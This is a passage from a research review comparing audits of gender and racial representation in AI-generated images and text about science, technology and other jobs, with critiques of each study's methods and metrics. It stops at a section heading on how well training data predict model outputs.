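The results for nurses cast doubt on part of this. Gupta and Brown report that 40% of the nurses SDXL generated were men, but three other audits of the same model found almost none. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, used a classifier they built and found that 0.7% of 10,000 nurses were men. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, and Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, sorted their images by hand and found no male nurses.

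Gupta and Brown worded their prompts differently from AlDahoul and colleagues and generated smaller images. They also set their labelling software, DeepFace, to return a label even when it found no face. Any of these choices could have raised the count of men. The software labelled 48 of 50 images correctly in their own check, which is evidence against large errors, but a random sample of that size would contain only two or three nurses. Their figures for historically female jobs, and therefore the trend between versions, are less reliable than their figures for technical jobs.

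Other audits confirm that image generators show few women in technical jobs. AlDahoul and colleagues examined 10,000 SDXL images per job and found that women made up 4.3% of mathematics scientists, 1.6% of computer engineers, 0.6% of programmers and 0.2% of geologists. Hammad and Sowah asked for "a scientist" 50 times and got 4% women from SDXL and none from Stable Cascade, a 2024 model from the same developer.

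### Midjourney

Lee (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Generates Stereotypical Images of Scientists but Can Also Detect Them*, used the Draw-A-Scientist Test on Midjourney 6.1. Lee generated 1,100 pictures with the prompt "draw a scientist" and scored 100 of them by hand with the standard checklist for children's drawings. Of the scientists pictured, 81% were men and 85% were white.

Lee also had a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, score all 1,100 pictures, and reports that it agreed with the human scores 79% of the time on the hand-scored set. That is only slightly above the roughly 77% expected from two unrelated sets of labels with the same totals, because most checklist items are nearly always present or nearly always absent. Agreement on gender was 72%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.05, and the kappa for race was about 0.08. People and software usually agree on the perceived gender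 of the person in a clear portrait, so the two sets of labels may have been matched incorrectly. Such an error would not affect the totals. The model judged 82% of the other 1,000 scientists to be men, close to Lee's own count, but only 67% to be white.

Weinmann and colleagues used the same version of Midjourney in spring 2025 to generate portraits of "a person", and 84% of them showed women. Asking for a scientist instead seems to have turned a large female majority into a large male one. One prompt also asked for a colour portrait photograph and the other for a drawing, but a difference of 65 points is hard to explain by style alone.

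An earlier test of Midjourney produced even more uniform images. In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were almost exclusively of white, older men. Weinmann and colleagues, whose team includes Messingschlager and Appel, describe these portraits as 2023 images of scientists. They add that prompts with words for competence produced images of men more often than prompts with words for warmth did.

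In the experiment that used prompts without a job, asking for "a competent person" cut the share of women in every model, but asking for "a warm person" left it roughly unchanged, at 45% in DALL·E 3, 81% in SDXL and 88% in Midjourney. SDXL and Midjourney may have had little room for an increase, but DALL·E 3 had plenty.

### Commercial models compared

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) is the widest comparison of commercial generators. In July and August 2025, Contreras gave 13 models the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work. A third of the jobs were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neutral. Men appeared in 93% of the pictures for the male jobs, 68% for the neutral jobs and 22.5% for the female jobs. Men's average share of US workers in those jobs was 81%, 50% and 17%.

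| Men's share, summer 2025 | Male jobs | Mixed jobs | Female jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% | 49% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | 73% |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 100% | 84% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 88% | 16% | 67% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 44% | 16% | 52% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 38% | 49% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% | 47% |

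A model's average gender balance reveals little about how it depicts particular jobs. Gen-4 generated almost as many men as women overall, but it had the largest gap between male and female jobs of any model, at 92 points compared with 64 in the workforce. Nova Canvas had nearly the same average but a gap of only about 26 points. Recraft V3 and GPT Image 1 depicted almost everyone as a man except in jobs that people associate with women, which is closer to a general male default than to an accurate picture of who does each job.

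The benchmark has several limitations. Each model's figure for a single group of jobs is based on about 25 images, so differences of 10 or even 20 points between models may be due to chance. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and judged the images, though a human rater's judgments matched the software's on 135 of 140 images. Contreras collected the workforce figures by asking four language models to look them up. The paper pools all 25 male jobs, which range from manual work to senior management, and gives no separate result for engineers or scientists.

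Hammad and Sowah generated 50 pictures for each of 30 jobs, apparently in 2024, and sorted them by hand. Women were 32% of the scientists from Emu, Meta's generator, and 76% of those from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the 30 jobs, including 82% of surgeons. OpenAI's software rewrote each prompt before generating the picture, often adding a gender and an ethnicity, which probably explains why women outnumbered men. A few of the paper's other percentages should be read with caution. For example, it reports that 65% of DALL·E 3's AI researchers were women, which is impossible with 50 pictures.

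OpenAI's image generators seem to have gone from showing mostly women to mostly men in technical work within about a year. In Gupta and Brown's small test of GPT-image-1, 16 of 20 programmers were men. That is a smaller share than in any version of Stable Diffusion, but with 20 pictures the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. In Contreras's benchmark, the same model showed men in 96% of the stereotypically male jobs. No audit, however, gave identical prompts to OpenAI's earlier and later models.

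Google's and OpenAI's newer models also have opposite gender defaults when the prompt names no job. Balestri generated 1,600 pictures with each company's model in early 2026, using phrases such as "a person" and "a human being". Women were 93.7% of the people in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's pictures, and men were 70.6% of those in GPT Image 1.5's. Pooling the two sets gives 61.5% women, which obscures the models' opposite and larger imbalances. Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias* also reports that when the student Gauri Sood asked for a realistic image of "a human", OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 mostly produced young white men, while Google's model, also known as Nano Banana, mostly produced young white women.

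Gemini depicts women by default, but it may not do so when asked for an engineer. Midjourney leaned towards women for "a person" but towards men for "a scientist", and Imagen 4, a separate Google model, showed men in 96% of the stereotypically male jobs. None of these audits covered video.

### Race

The commercial models' generic pictures are skewed more heavily toward white people than toward either gender. In Balestri's audit, the classifier labelled nearly everyone as white, and found no Black people among Gemini's 1,600 pictures and 38 among OpenAI's. Race labels are less reliable than gender labels, but correcting any plausible amount of error would still not produce a large Black or East Asian share.

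SDXL defaulted to white people less often. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked it for "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, 47% of the people were white, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% of another Asian background. Naming a job changed the mix considerably, as SDXL's shares below show.

| SDXL, 10,000 pictures per job | White | Black | Middle Eastern | Indian | East or Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
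| Computer engineer | 28% | 17% | 21% | 25% | 2% |
| Programmer | 50% | 16% | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| Mathematics scientist | 57% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 3% |
| Geologist | 80% | 5% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| Security guard | 7% | 88% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Black people made up a third of the people SDXL generated from a generic prompt, at most 17% of those in these four technical jobs, and 88% of its security guards. The comparison with the generic prompt is inexact because only the job prompts asked for a close-up headshot. The job prompts all used the same wording, however, and the differences between jobs show that "default whiteness" is only part of the pattern. SDXL also associated computer engineering with Indian and Middle Eastern men, and geology with white men.

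In images from the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested, white people were 59.1% of everyone pictured but 50.5% of the engineers and 54.2% of the scientists, mainly because DeepFace labelled more of the people in technical jobs as Asian. Across all jobs, it labelled 13% of the people in SDXL's images as Asian, whereas AlDahoul and colleagues found only 2–3% in three technical jobs and none in geology in images from the same model.

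The categories may explain some of this disagreement. Both classifiers treat Indian as a separate group, but DeepFace applied that label to only 0.7% of the people from all four versions. US employment statistics count Indian people as Asian. On that definition, the share of Asian people rises from 2% to about 27% among AlDahoul and colleagues' computer engineers, and from 2% to 11% among their programmers. The two classifiers may also separate the groups differently, and the prompts and picture sizes differed. Until someone runs both classifiers on the same pictures, it is reasonable to claim that Stable Diffusion shows more Asian people in technical jobs, but how many more is uncertain.

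A model can include a group but make its members look alike. To measure this, AlDahoul and colleagues had SDXL generate 1,000 pictures for each of six named races. A neural network turned each face into a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated how similar each list was to the others of the same race, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. White faces were the most varied, and Middle Eastern faces, with an average similarity of 0.61, were the least. Every Middle Eastern man in the sample the researchers inspected had a beard and brown skin.

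The network was trained on photographs of celebrities, so it may be better at telling apart people from groups that are common among celebrities. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same network's similarity score for Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41 after AlDahoul and colleagues trained SDXL further on a more varied set of photographs. The original pictures must therefore have been less varied than the model was capable of producing.

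The claim that race is now a bigger problem than gender needs more care. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tested eight downloadable models from 2022 to 2024 with 47,040 prompts, covering 179 professions as well as personal traits and relationships. They report that the newer models were fairly balanced by sex but did much worse on race. Their score is based on cosine similarity, which compares the shares in the pictures with the shares in the real population:

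score = (cosine similarity + 1) / 2

This formula gives high scores even to very unbalanced sets, particularly when there are few groups. If the target is half women and half men, a set with no women still scores 0.85. If the target is four equal racial groups, an entirely white set scores 0.75. Race would therefore score lower than sex even if a model were equally one-sided on both. The eight models' overall scores of 0.82 to 0.89 are compatible with a severe imbalance. The finding about sex also doesn't contradict the audits in which nearly every programmer was a man.

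None of these audits reports race and gender together for technical jobs, but their separate totals limit the possible size of each combined group. Of the 100 scientists in Lee's hand-scored set, 81 were men and 85 were white, so at least 66 were white men and at most 15 were women of colour. AlDahoul and colleagues' figures allow tighter limits. SDXL produced about 59 women in 10,000 pictures of programmers, so Black women made up at most 0.6% of the total, and almost all of the 16% of programmers shown as Black were men. Among geologists, Black women made up at most 0.2%.

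### How the people look

Midjourney's images of scientists match the stereotype of a scientist more closely than children's drawings do. This table uses Miller and colleagues' analysis of US children's drawings and Lee's hand counts of Midjourney images.

| | Children's drawings, to 2016 | Midjourney 6.1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 19% |
| Lab coat | about 50% | 97% |
| Glasses (or goggles, in the drawings) | 38% | 97% |
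| Indoors | 78% | 60% |

Children leave out details that are hard to draw, which may explain some of the missing glasses and coats. Even so, 97% leaves almost no room for scientists who work at a computer, in a field or on a ship. Just over half of the Midjourney scientists, and nearly two thirds of the men, had facial hair.

The generated scientists also tended to be older. Lee judged 58% of them to be middle-aged or elderly, and Messingschlager and Appel also found mostly older people in their portraits. The generic people in Balestri's audit looked much younger. When Luo and colleagues prompted models for "an attractive person", at least 99% of the people from the five models they list were under about 30. Models usually default to young adults, so the older age of generated scientists seems to come from the job.

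Whether people smile in generated portraits depends far more on the model than on their gender. When Weinmann and colleagues prompted image models for portraits of "a man" and "a woman" in 2025, everyone in the DALL·E 3 portraits smiled, as did 97% of the people in the SDXL portraits, but only two of the 256 people in the Midjourney portraits did. In the DALL·E 3 and SDXL portraits, women had stronger smiles than men, with the corners of the mouth rising by an average of 16.6 degrees compared with 14.0 for men.

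The other differences were also small in absolute terms. Across all three models, women's heads tilted by an average of 7.7 degrees and men's by 5.6, and men's faces filled 13% of the picture, compared with 10% for women's. A viewer would hardly notice two extra degrees of tilt in one portrait, but might over hundreds. These prompts named no job, so it is still unknown whether women engineers smile more than men engineers in generated pictures. A fair test would use separate prompts for "a woman engineer" and "a man engineer", because prompts that don't specify gender often produce too few women to compare.

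### Language and country

Job titles convey more about gender in some languages than in others. In German, Spanish and French, the basic word for many jobs is grammatically masculine, even when speakers use it for anyone. The Technical University of Munich's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025) describes a study of nine languages by researchers there and at TU Darmstadt. The researchers compared four kinds of prompt: the basic job title, an indirect description such as "a person working as a doctor", an explicitly feminine title, and the German form with an asterisk that is meant to include everyone.

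The basic masculine titles gave the most skewed pictures. "Accountant" produced mostly white men, for example, while caring jobs produced mostly women. Neutral descriptions and the asterisk reduced the skew only slightly and made the pictures match the request less well. Feminine titles produced women almost exclusively.

Grammar can't explain all of the variation between languages. Switching from French to Spanish increased the gender bias substantially, although both languages mark the gender of job titles in the same way. A likely reason is that the models learned the two languages from different captions and in different amounts, but the results don't show whether this is the cause. Because the bias varies by language, figures from English prompts, which make up nearly all of the evidence on scientists and engineers, may not hold for people who write in another language.

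A user's location may affect the images even when the language stays the same. Hammad and Sowah used Meta's Emu through WhatsApp on reset phones. When they used a Pakistani number and asked in English for a politician, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. Using a Ghanaian number produced pictures with Ghanaian flags. Meta hasn't confirmed that it uses the number's country code to generate images. If it does, an audit from a single country could miss much of the racial variety that users elsewhere see, or report variety that they don't see.

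### Hospital jobs

Medicine is a useful comparison because men dominate some of its jobs and women dominate others. Vandewiele and colleagues generated 15,000 portraits of people in five hospital jobs, using six downloadable models, the newest from September 2025. All 3,000 nurses were women. In five of the models, including SDXL, 92–100% of surgeons were men, while the researchers cite a figure of 17% women among surgeons in the UK. In the sixth, FLUX.1-dev, released by Black Forest Labs in 2024, only 23% of surgeons and 17% of hospital directors were men, but 73% of cardiologists were men and every nurse was a woman. This model's overall lean towards women changed who appears in several senior jobs but did not remove the link between gender and job.

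### Why the results differ

Two audits of SDXL found very different shares of women when the prompt didn't state a job. Women were 35% of the people generated for "a photo of a person" in AlDahoul and colleagues' audit and 88% for "color portrait photograph of a person" in Weinmann and colleagues'. The second figure comes from only 64 images, but its margin of error is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is the wording, perhaps because the model associates "portrait" with pictures in which women are more common, though the two teams may also have used different settings.

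Vandewiele and colleagues' experiment, which changed only one adjective in the prompt at a time, supports that explanation. In SDXL, men were 82% of paramedics with no adjective and 20% when the prompt asked for "a beautiful portrait". In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, the share ranged from 21% for "beautiful" to 94% for "corporate". The share of men in SDXL stayed between 90% and 100% for surgeons and did not change for nurses. Wording seems to matter most for jobs that are only moderately associated with one gender, which would explain why audits disagree much more about "a person" than about Stable Diffusion's programmers.

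Some disagreements between studies remain hard to resolve. Images from FLUX.1-dev skewed strongly towards women in the hospital study, whereas Contreras found only men in the stereotypically male jobs with FLUX1.1 [pro], a commercial model from the same developer. The two tests used different models, jobs and prompts; one set of prompts requested polished portraits and the other people at work. Separating these effects would require running the same prompts in both models.

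The choice of baseline can also change which model looks fairer, even when the pictures are the same. Contreras scored 13 models by how close their pictures came to an even gender split, and Nova Canvas scored highest. Compared with the US workforce, however, Nova Canvas showed 17 points too few men in male-dominated jobs and 20 points too many in female-dominated ones. Google's Imagen 4 was off by 15 points and 1 point, and the two models did equally well on mixed jobs. Imagen 4 would therefore better suit a user who wants pictures that resemble the present workforce, while Nova Canvas would suit one who wants equal numbers of men and women in every job.

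## Who appears in generated text about science and technology jobs

Most image generators depict engineers and programmers as men. By contrast, language models released since about 2023 often write about women in professions that men dominate. They still depict manual workers mostly as men, though, and they describe women and men in the same job differently. Race is harder to study in text because a story or biography can leave it out. Most of the evidence on race comes from a single audit that made the models state it.

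### Profiles of workers in 41 jobs

Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of people in a given job in the United States, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. They requested each profile in a separate session so that a model couldn't adjust a profile to balance earlier ones. The study covered 41 jobs, with 1,000 profiles per job from DeepSeek and 10,000 per job from each of the other models. That is about 1.27 million profiles, although the paper reports more than 1.5 million.

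In several scientific and professional jobs, the models reversed the real gender balance:

| Job | Women in the US workforce, 2023 | Women in the generated profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 15% | 78% in Gemini 2.5 |
| Software developer | 20% | 85% in Gemini 2.5 |
| Chemist | 36% | A majority in three of the four models |
| Doctor | 46% | A majority in three of the four models |
| Chef | 23% | 59–100%, a majority in all four models |

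In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and job (four models, 41 jobs), most of the generated profiles had the opposite gender from most of the workforce. Twenty of these reversals turned a male majority into a female one, and Gemini accounted for 10 reversals. The models added women to laboratory and software jobs, while the surplus of men was largest among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

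Within a job, most of the models produced profiles of almost entirely one gender. In the median job, the more common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini. Average entropy, a measure of variety where 1 is an even split, was 0.66 in the workforce, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral.

When a model gives chemists the same gender nearly every time, 10,000 profiles provide little more information than 100 would, so the huge sample is less informative than it looks. An average over all the jobs depends on about 41 near-binary choices per model, and a small change in a model's preferences could switch a profession from almost all men to almost all women.

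### Why women come out both over- and under-represented

The models generated too many women on average, but the pooled regression estimates a shortfall of 6.1 percentage points. The average covers all 41 jobs, so a job such as software developer, where Gemini generated 65 points too many women, raises it a lot. The regression figure comes from a single point on the fitted curve, for a job in which women hold about 36% of the positions, the median for the set. For such a job, the estimated share of women in the generated text is about 30%.

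Most of the models don't show this shortfall individually. At the same point on their own curves, GPT-4 overrepresented women by 10.7 percentage points, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9. Only Gemini underrepresented them, by 7.6 points, and that result depends on the method. Van der Linden and colleagues used a regression that gives less weight to unusual jobs, which for Gemini probably include engineer and software developer. The coefficients they report for an ordinary regression give a share of about 37% women for Gemini, slightly above their share of the workforce.

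The pooled figure is a poor guide to science jobs. Women are 36% of US chemists, so the pooled curve would predict about 30% women in the chemist profiles, but three of the four models made most chemists women. Women are better described as over-represented in the technical professions in this audit.

### Race in the profiles

Averaged over jobs and models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points below the workforce figure, and the share of Black workers was 9 points below. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above, and the share of Asian workers was 12 points above. Some of the white shortfall may come from differences in how people who are both white and Hispanic were counted, but that can't explain the most extreme result in science. Mistral's share of Asian biologists was 87 points above the workforce figure, and its share of white biologists was 84 points below. So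 at least 87% of its biologists were Asian, compared with at most 13% in the workforce statistics.

The surplus of Asian workers varied by model and job. In a job with a typical Asian share, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral generated slightly too few Asian people, by 3 to 4 percentage points, while Gemini generated 12.6 points too many. The pooled slope for Asian workers was about 3.1, where 1 would match the workforce, so the models greatly exaggerated the differences in Asian share between jobs. Some of the associations have no obvious basis in employment, such as DeepSeek's 82-point surplus of Asian librarians.

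Black workers were nearly absent from most jobs in the generated text. For a job where they hold about 11% of real positions, their share estimated from the fitted curves was under 0.4% for every model. Ordinary regression gives somewhat higher estimates, but none above about 2%. GPT-4 did generate Black people as security guards and bus drivers.

Gemini's racial mix was the most varied of the four models, with an average entropy of 1.26 compared with 1.32 in the workforce. The other three scored between 0.62 and 0.83. But Gemini also underrepresented white workers the most, by 44 percentage points in the median job, so its variety was realistic but its proportions were wrong. In some jobs it produced almost no variety. For example, 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

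### Main characters in stories

Profiles with a field for gender are an unusual kind of writing, so it matters whether ordinary stories show the same surplus of women. Chen and colleagues asked ten models for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given job. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, three of Google's smaller Gemma 2 models, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Each model wrote 75 stories per job for 106 jobs, again in separate sessions.

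Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to more than 80% of the stories, depending on the model. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 jobs, while men reached that level in only five. Every model wrote about fewer men than expected from either US workforce data or people's stereotype ratings. The gap with the workforce averaged between 14 and 29 percentage points. In some jobs that people rate as neutral or slightly male, including lawyer, most characters were women.

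The order of the jobs changed much less. For all ten models, this order correlated more strongly with the stereotype ratings than with the workforce. Kendall's tau was 0.74 with the ratings and 0.66 with the workforce for Gemma 2 2B, 0.57 and 0.54 for GPT-4o, and 0.46 and 0.34 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The size of that difference is uncertain because the coarser job categories in the employment statistics could account for some of it. For GPT-4o, the difference is fewer than two pairs of jobs in every hundred. The stronger result is that both values are well above zero. The models wrote mostly about women, but the men they wrote about were concentrated in jobs that people think of as male. This pattern looks mainly like an overall shift toward women.

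Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the ratings least closely, putting about 73% of job pairs in the same order, compared with 87% for Gemma 2 2B. In the profiles, Gemini 2.5 reversed the workforce majority most often. The link between gender and job may be weaker in Google's larger models than in other models, although the two audits used different model versions and tasks.

### Models released in 2026

Women are still overrepresented in at least one prominent job. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six models each create 30 characters who were chief executives in the United States. The models were GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.7-Max. Women made up 77% to 100% of each model's characters. Thirty characters per model is a small sample, but every model's share of women was far above both an even split and the actual share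 among US chief executives, which is 33%.

Zheng and colleagues propose using the resident population, with each person counting equally, as the default baseline for invented characters, which makes the target about half women for every job. They argue against defaulting to the workforce because its shares result from education, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and the statistics can't separate the fair causes from the unfair ones. They accept that a user who wants to simulate the actual workforce needs a different target. The 77% share of women among these chief executives is above every candidate baseline, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of the surplus.

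The whole test covered six roles in 12 countries or regions, and it suggests that modal output has continued too. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's gender mix with the local population's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no overlap. When the prompt didn't ask for demographic details, the models averaged between 0.116 and 0.291. Against an evenly divided population, a model that generated only one gender would score about 0.31, which is close to the highest average. A model would get the lowest average if about 87% of its characters in every role had the same gender. The measure doesn't record which gender is overrepresented, so these averages don't show which roles went to women.

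Gender was also the only attribute that Zheng and colleagues could compare across all six models with these open prompts, because their software counted only explicit statements. When other prompts required a gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, the results for the last three were far from the resident population, with an average divergence between 0.51 and 0.61 across the three.

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, looked for a trend across model generations. They collected 10,000 profiles from each of 12 models, including nine from OpenAI that ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family. Their measure was Cramér's V:

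V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

χ² measures how far the counts in a table of, say, gender by occupation differ from those expected if the two were unrelated, n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories. V is 0 when every occupation has the same gender mix, even if that mix is 90% women, so it can show that gender and occupation are linked but not that one gender is overrepresented overall.

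Cao and colleagues found no steady improvement across model generations. Within the identity and social categories they tested, some associations weakened in one generation and returned in a later one. Their prompt asked for 20 "diverse" profiles in one reply, which encourages the model to make each person different from the last. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone asks for a single engineer.

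### How the models describe women and men

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B generate personas and biographies for 63 occupations without specifying a gender, then used pronouns and titles such as "Ms." to sort the results. Women were the majority in most occupations, including most of those that men dominate, and the newer GPT-4o-mini produced a larger share of women than GPT-3.5 did. An earlier version of the paper lists technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters as exceptions where women's share had barely changed.

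Non-binary people were almost absent. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced none, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

To compare the descriptions, Mickel and colleagues collected at least 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each job and prompt, leaving out jobs in which either gender was below 10%. They then worked in four steps:

1. They found the words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender than the other, within the same job.
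2. They generated a second set of texts with prompts that did specify "a woman" or "a man", and found the distinctive words in those.
3. They removed the pronouns and turned the remaining words into word embeddings.
4. They measured how far each distinctive word in the first set was from its nearest match in the second, and averaged the distances.

The score for a group of texts is a difference between two of these averages:

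score = distance to the words for specified women − distance to the words for specified men

A negative score means that the wording resembles what the model writes when asked to write about a woman. In every job and model with enough data, texts about women scored negative and texts about men positive. The models wrote about women differently even when the prompt didn't mention gender.

The distinctive words for GPT-4o-mini's engineers included "empowered" and "young" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men. With gender specified, they included "awards" and "underserved" for women and "opensource" and "venture" for men. More of the women's distinctive words concerned recognition and social purpose, while more of the men's concerned technology and business.

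Across occupations, words related to empathy, yoga, passion, diversity and advocacy were associated more with women, and words related to sports more with men. The earlier version also found more words about appearance for women. Contrary to the stereotype, family words were more distinctive of men.

These results are stronger evidence that the wording differs than of how much it differs. A word can be statistically significant and still appear in few of the texts. Mickel and colleagues also report that 90% of their 1,500 clusters of related words were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender, but a cluster that matters in only one or two jobs will almost automatically be more prevalent for one gender. The 30 clusters behind their main conclusions are more convincing because each appeared in at least three occupations in every model. They also report that the scores for software engineers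 doubled between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but the score is a difference between two distances, so it can double without the texts changing much.

These differences may not all be harmful. Mickel and colleagues object even to positive words such as "prestigious" and "inspire", because sociologists have argued that praising exceptional women makes success look like a matter of individual effort and hides the barriers women face. But a girl who reads about an award-winning engineer might draw a different lesson. The words "advocate" and "diversity" are easier to criticize, because they suggest that women engineers have a second job that the men don't have.

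The profiles showed no such difference in pay. In the US, male software developers earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones, but three of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested gave both the same salary. Across jobs for which a model had generated both women and men, the median gap was zero for those three models and $750 for Gemini, compared with $7,592 in reality. This comparison leaves out many of the most one-sided jobs. The result may also depend on the task, since GPT-3.5 assigned higher salaries to male job candidates in a study cited by Mickel and colleagues.

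### Letters and bedtime stories

In earlier studies of how models present people, researchers usually told the model the person's gender. *Neutrality Bites*, a 2026 study of animal stories, summarises Lucy and Bamman's finding that GPT-3's stories focused on appearance when describing feminine characters and gave masculine characters more power. In 2023, Wan and colleagues studied recommendation letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. According to Chen and colleagues, the letters tended to describe women as kind or great to work with and men as experts or standouts in their industry. That difference could matter for a technical job, where an employer is likely to look for expertise first.

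Biased associations in a model don't always lead to weaker text. Morehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women, yet wrote equally strong cover letters for male and female applicants. This doesn't contradict the study of recommendation letters, because the two studies used different models and kinds of letter, and two letters can be equally strong while praising different qualities.

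The pattern in more recent children's stories is similar but small. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for either a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about acting and achieving, or about one extra word in every two stories, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and relationships. The collection had only 320 words about careers, too few to show whether sons hear about more engineers.

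### Why text and images give different results

Generated text and images differ even when the models come from the same company. Google's Gemini 2.5 portrayed most engineers as women, while its image model Imagen 4 showed mostly men in stereotypically male jobs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT Image 1 differed in much the same way. A single company-wide policy on gender can't explain this difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training increased the share of women in the text.

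Errors in counting are too small to explain the contrast. The format of the request matters more, because text can leave gender open. *Neutrality Bites* cites a study by Gillespie in which leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often left the gender of a character in an ambiguous story unstated. Most text audits remove that option by requiring a gender field or a full name, or discard texts without a clear gender. They therefore measure which gender a model assigns when it must assign one or happens to, while an ordinary request may often produce a character whose gender is unstated.

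The gender balance also depends on the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote mostly about women when Chen and colleagues asked for stories, but their answers were closer to the workforce's actual gender balance when Bas asked them to guess a worker's gender. This is perhaps because inventing a character leaves more room for aims other than matching the workforce.

Taking the job out of the request can also reverse the result. *The Personality Trap*, a 2026 study of personas that weren't built around a named occupation, found that Llama 3.1 70B generated more men than women, although the same model favoured women in Mickel and colleagues' job biographies. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini almost never generated non-binary people in the biographies. A model that favours women in job biographies will therefore not necessarily do so in other text.

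Women were overrepresented in professional jobs in profiles, biographies and stories from several companies' models, and the audits identified gender in different ways, so the pattern is more than an artefact of one prompt. The findings on race have much weaker support. The racial figures for scientists come from one prompt that named the United States and required an ethnicity, so nobody knows how often Mistral would make a biologist Asian in a story that left race open.

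Generated text and images show some of the same links between groups and jobs. Nurses in the profiles were mostly women, as in most image audits. Security guard was one of the few jobs for which GPT-4, like the image model SDXL, generated many Black people. Both kinds of model also associated some scientific and computing jobs with Asian people, although the jobs differed.

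## What models learn from their training data

Image and text models both learn first from material that people have put online, but generated pictures show mostly men in technical jobs, while generated text often favours women. A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can count who appears in it and compare the counts with the model's output. The counts predict most of the variation in gender across jobs and social roles in generated pictures, and the way people write captions accounts for much of the remaining skew. The counts match generated text less closely.

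### How a caption becomes an association

Suppose a web page has a picture of a man in a hard hat with the caption "Engineer inspecting a bridge". The caption doesn't mention his gender. A diffusion model still learns from the pairing during its training on noisy pictures:

1. When the noise covers nearly everything, the caption is the best remaining clue to what is underneath.
2. Because the hidden picture shows a man, an estimate that leans towards a man's face and build has a slightly smaller error. Training adjusts the network in that direction.
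3. Other pictures of engineers push the network towards whoever they show. If 75% of them show men, adjustments towards men outnumber those towards women by three to one.

The estimate with the lowest squared error weights each possibility by how common it is in the training data. If women are 25% of the engineers in that data, a network that learned this estimate perfectly would also show women as 25% of engineers, and any larger skew needs another explanation.

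The text encoder CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions. If a batch of training pairs contains an engineer with a beard and a nurse without one, the beard helps CLIP match the right picture to "engineer", so the numbers that represent that word move closer to those that represent bearded men. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, point out that this procedure never uses demographic labels. It depends only on which words and pictures occur together.

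### Who appears in the training pictures

LAION-400M is a public set of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Girrbach and colleagues used software to find the people in it, discarded those too small to label reliably, and labelled the remaining 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. About 42% were men and 35% were women. For the rest, the gender was unclear or the box drawn around them contained people of both genders.

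White people were the largest labelled racial group, at about 28% of everyone, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The software found no clear sign of race in more than half of the people, so white people were well over half of those with a race label. Human raters often disagree about such labels, but not nearly enough to erase a gap of that size.

Girrbach and colleagues say CLIP models treat men as the default because the training data contains more men than women. For technical jobs, this can be only part of the explanation, because the gender mix within each job matters much more than the overall total. Men were about 55% of the people with a clear gender in the training data, but 97–100% of the programmers in audits of Stable Diffusion.

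Only 17% of the pictures with people showed both men and women, so most captions of people appeared with one gender only. This makes it easy for a model to link a caption's words to that gender. The links go well beyond jobs. In pictures whose captions contained a crime-related word, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high as usual, and the share of Black people was about one and a half times as high.

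### How much the data predict

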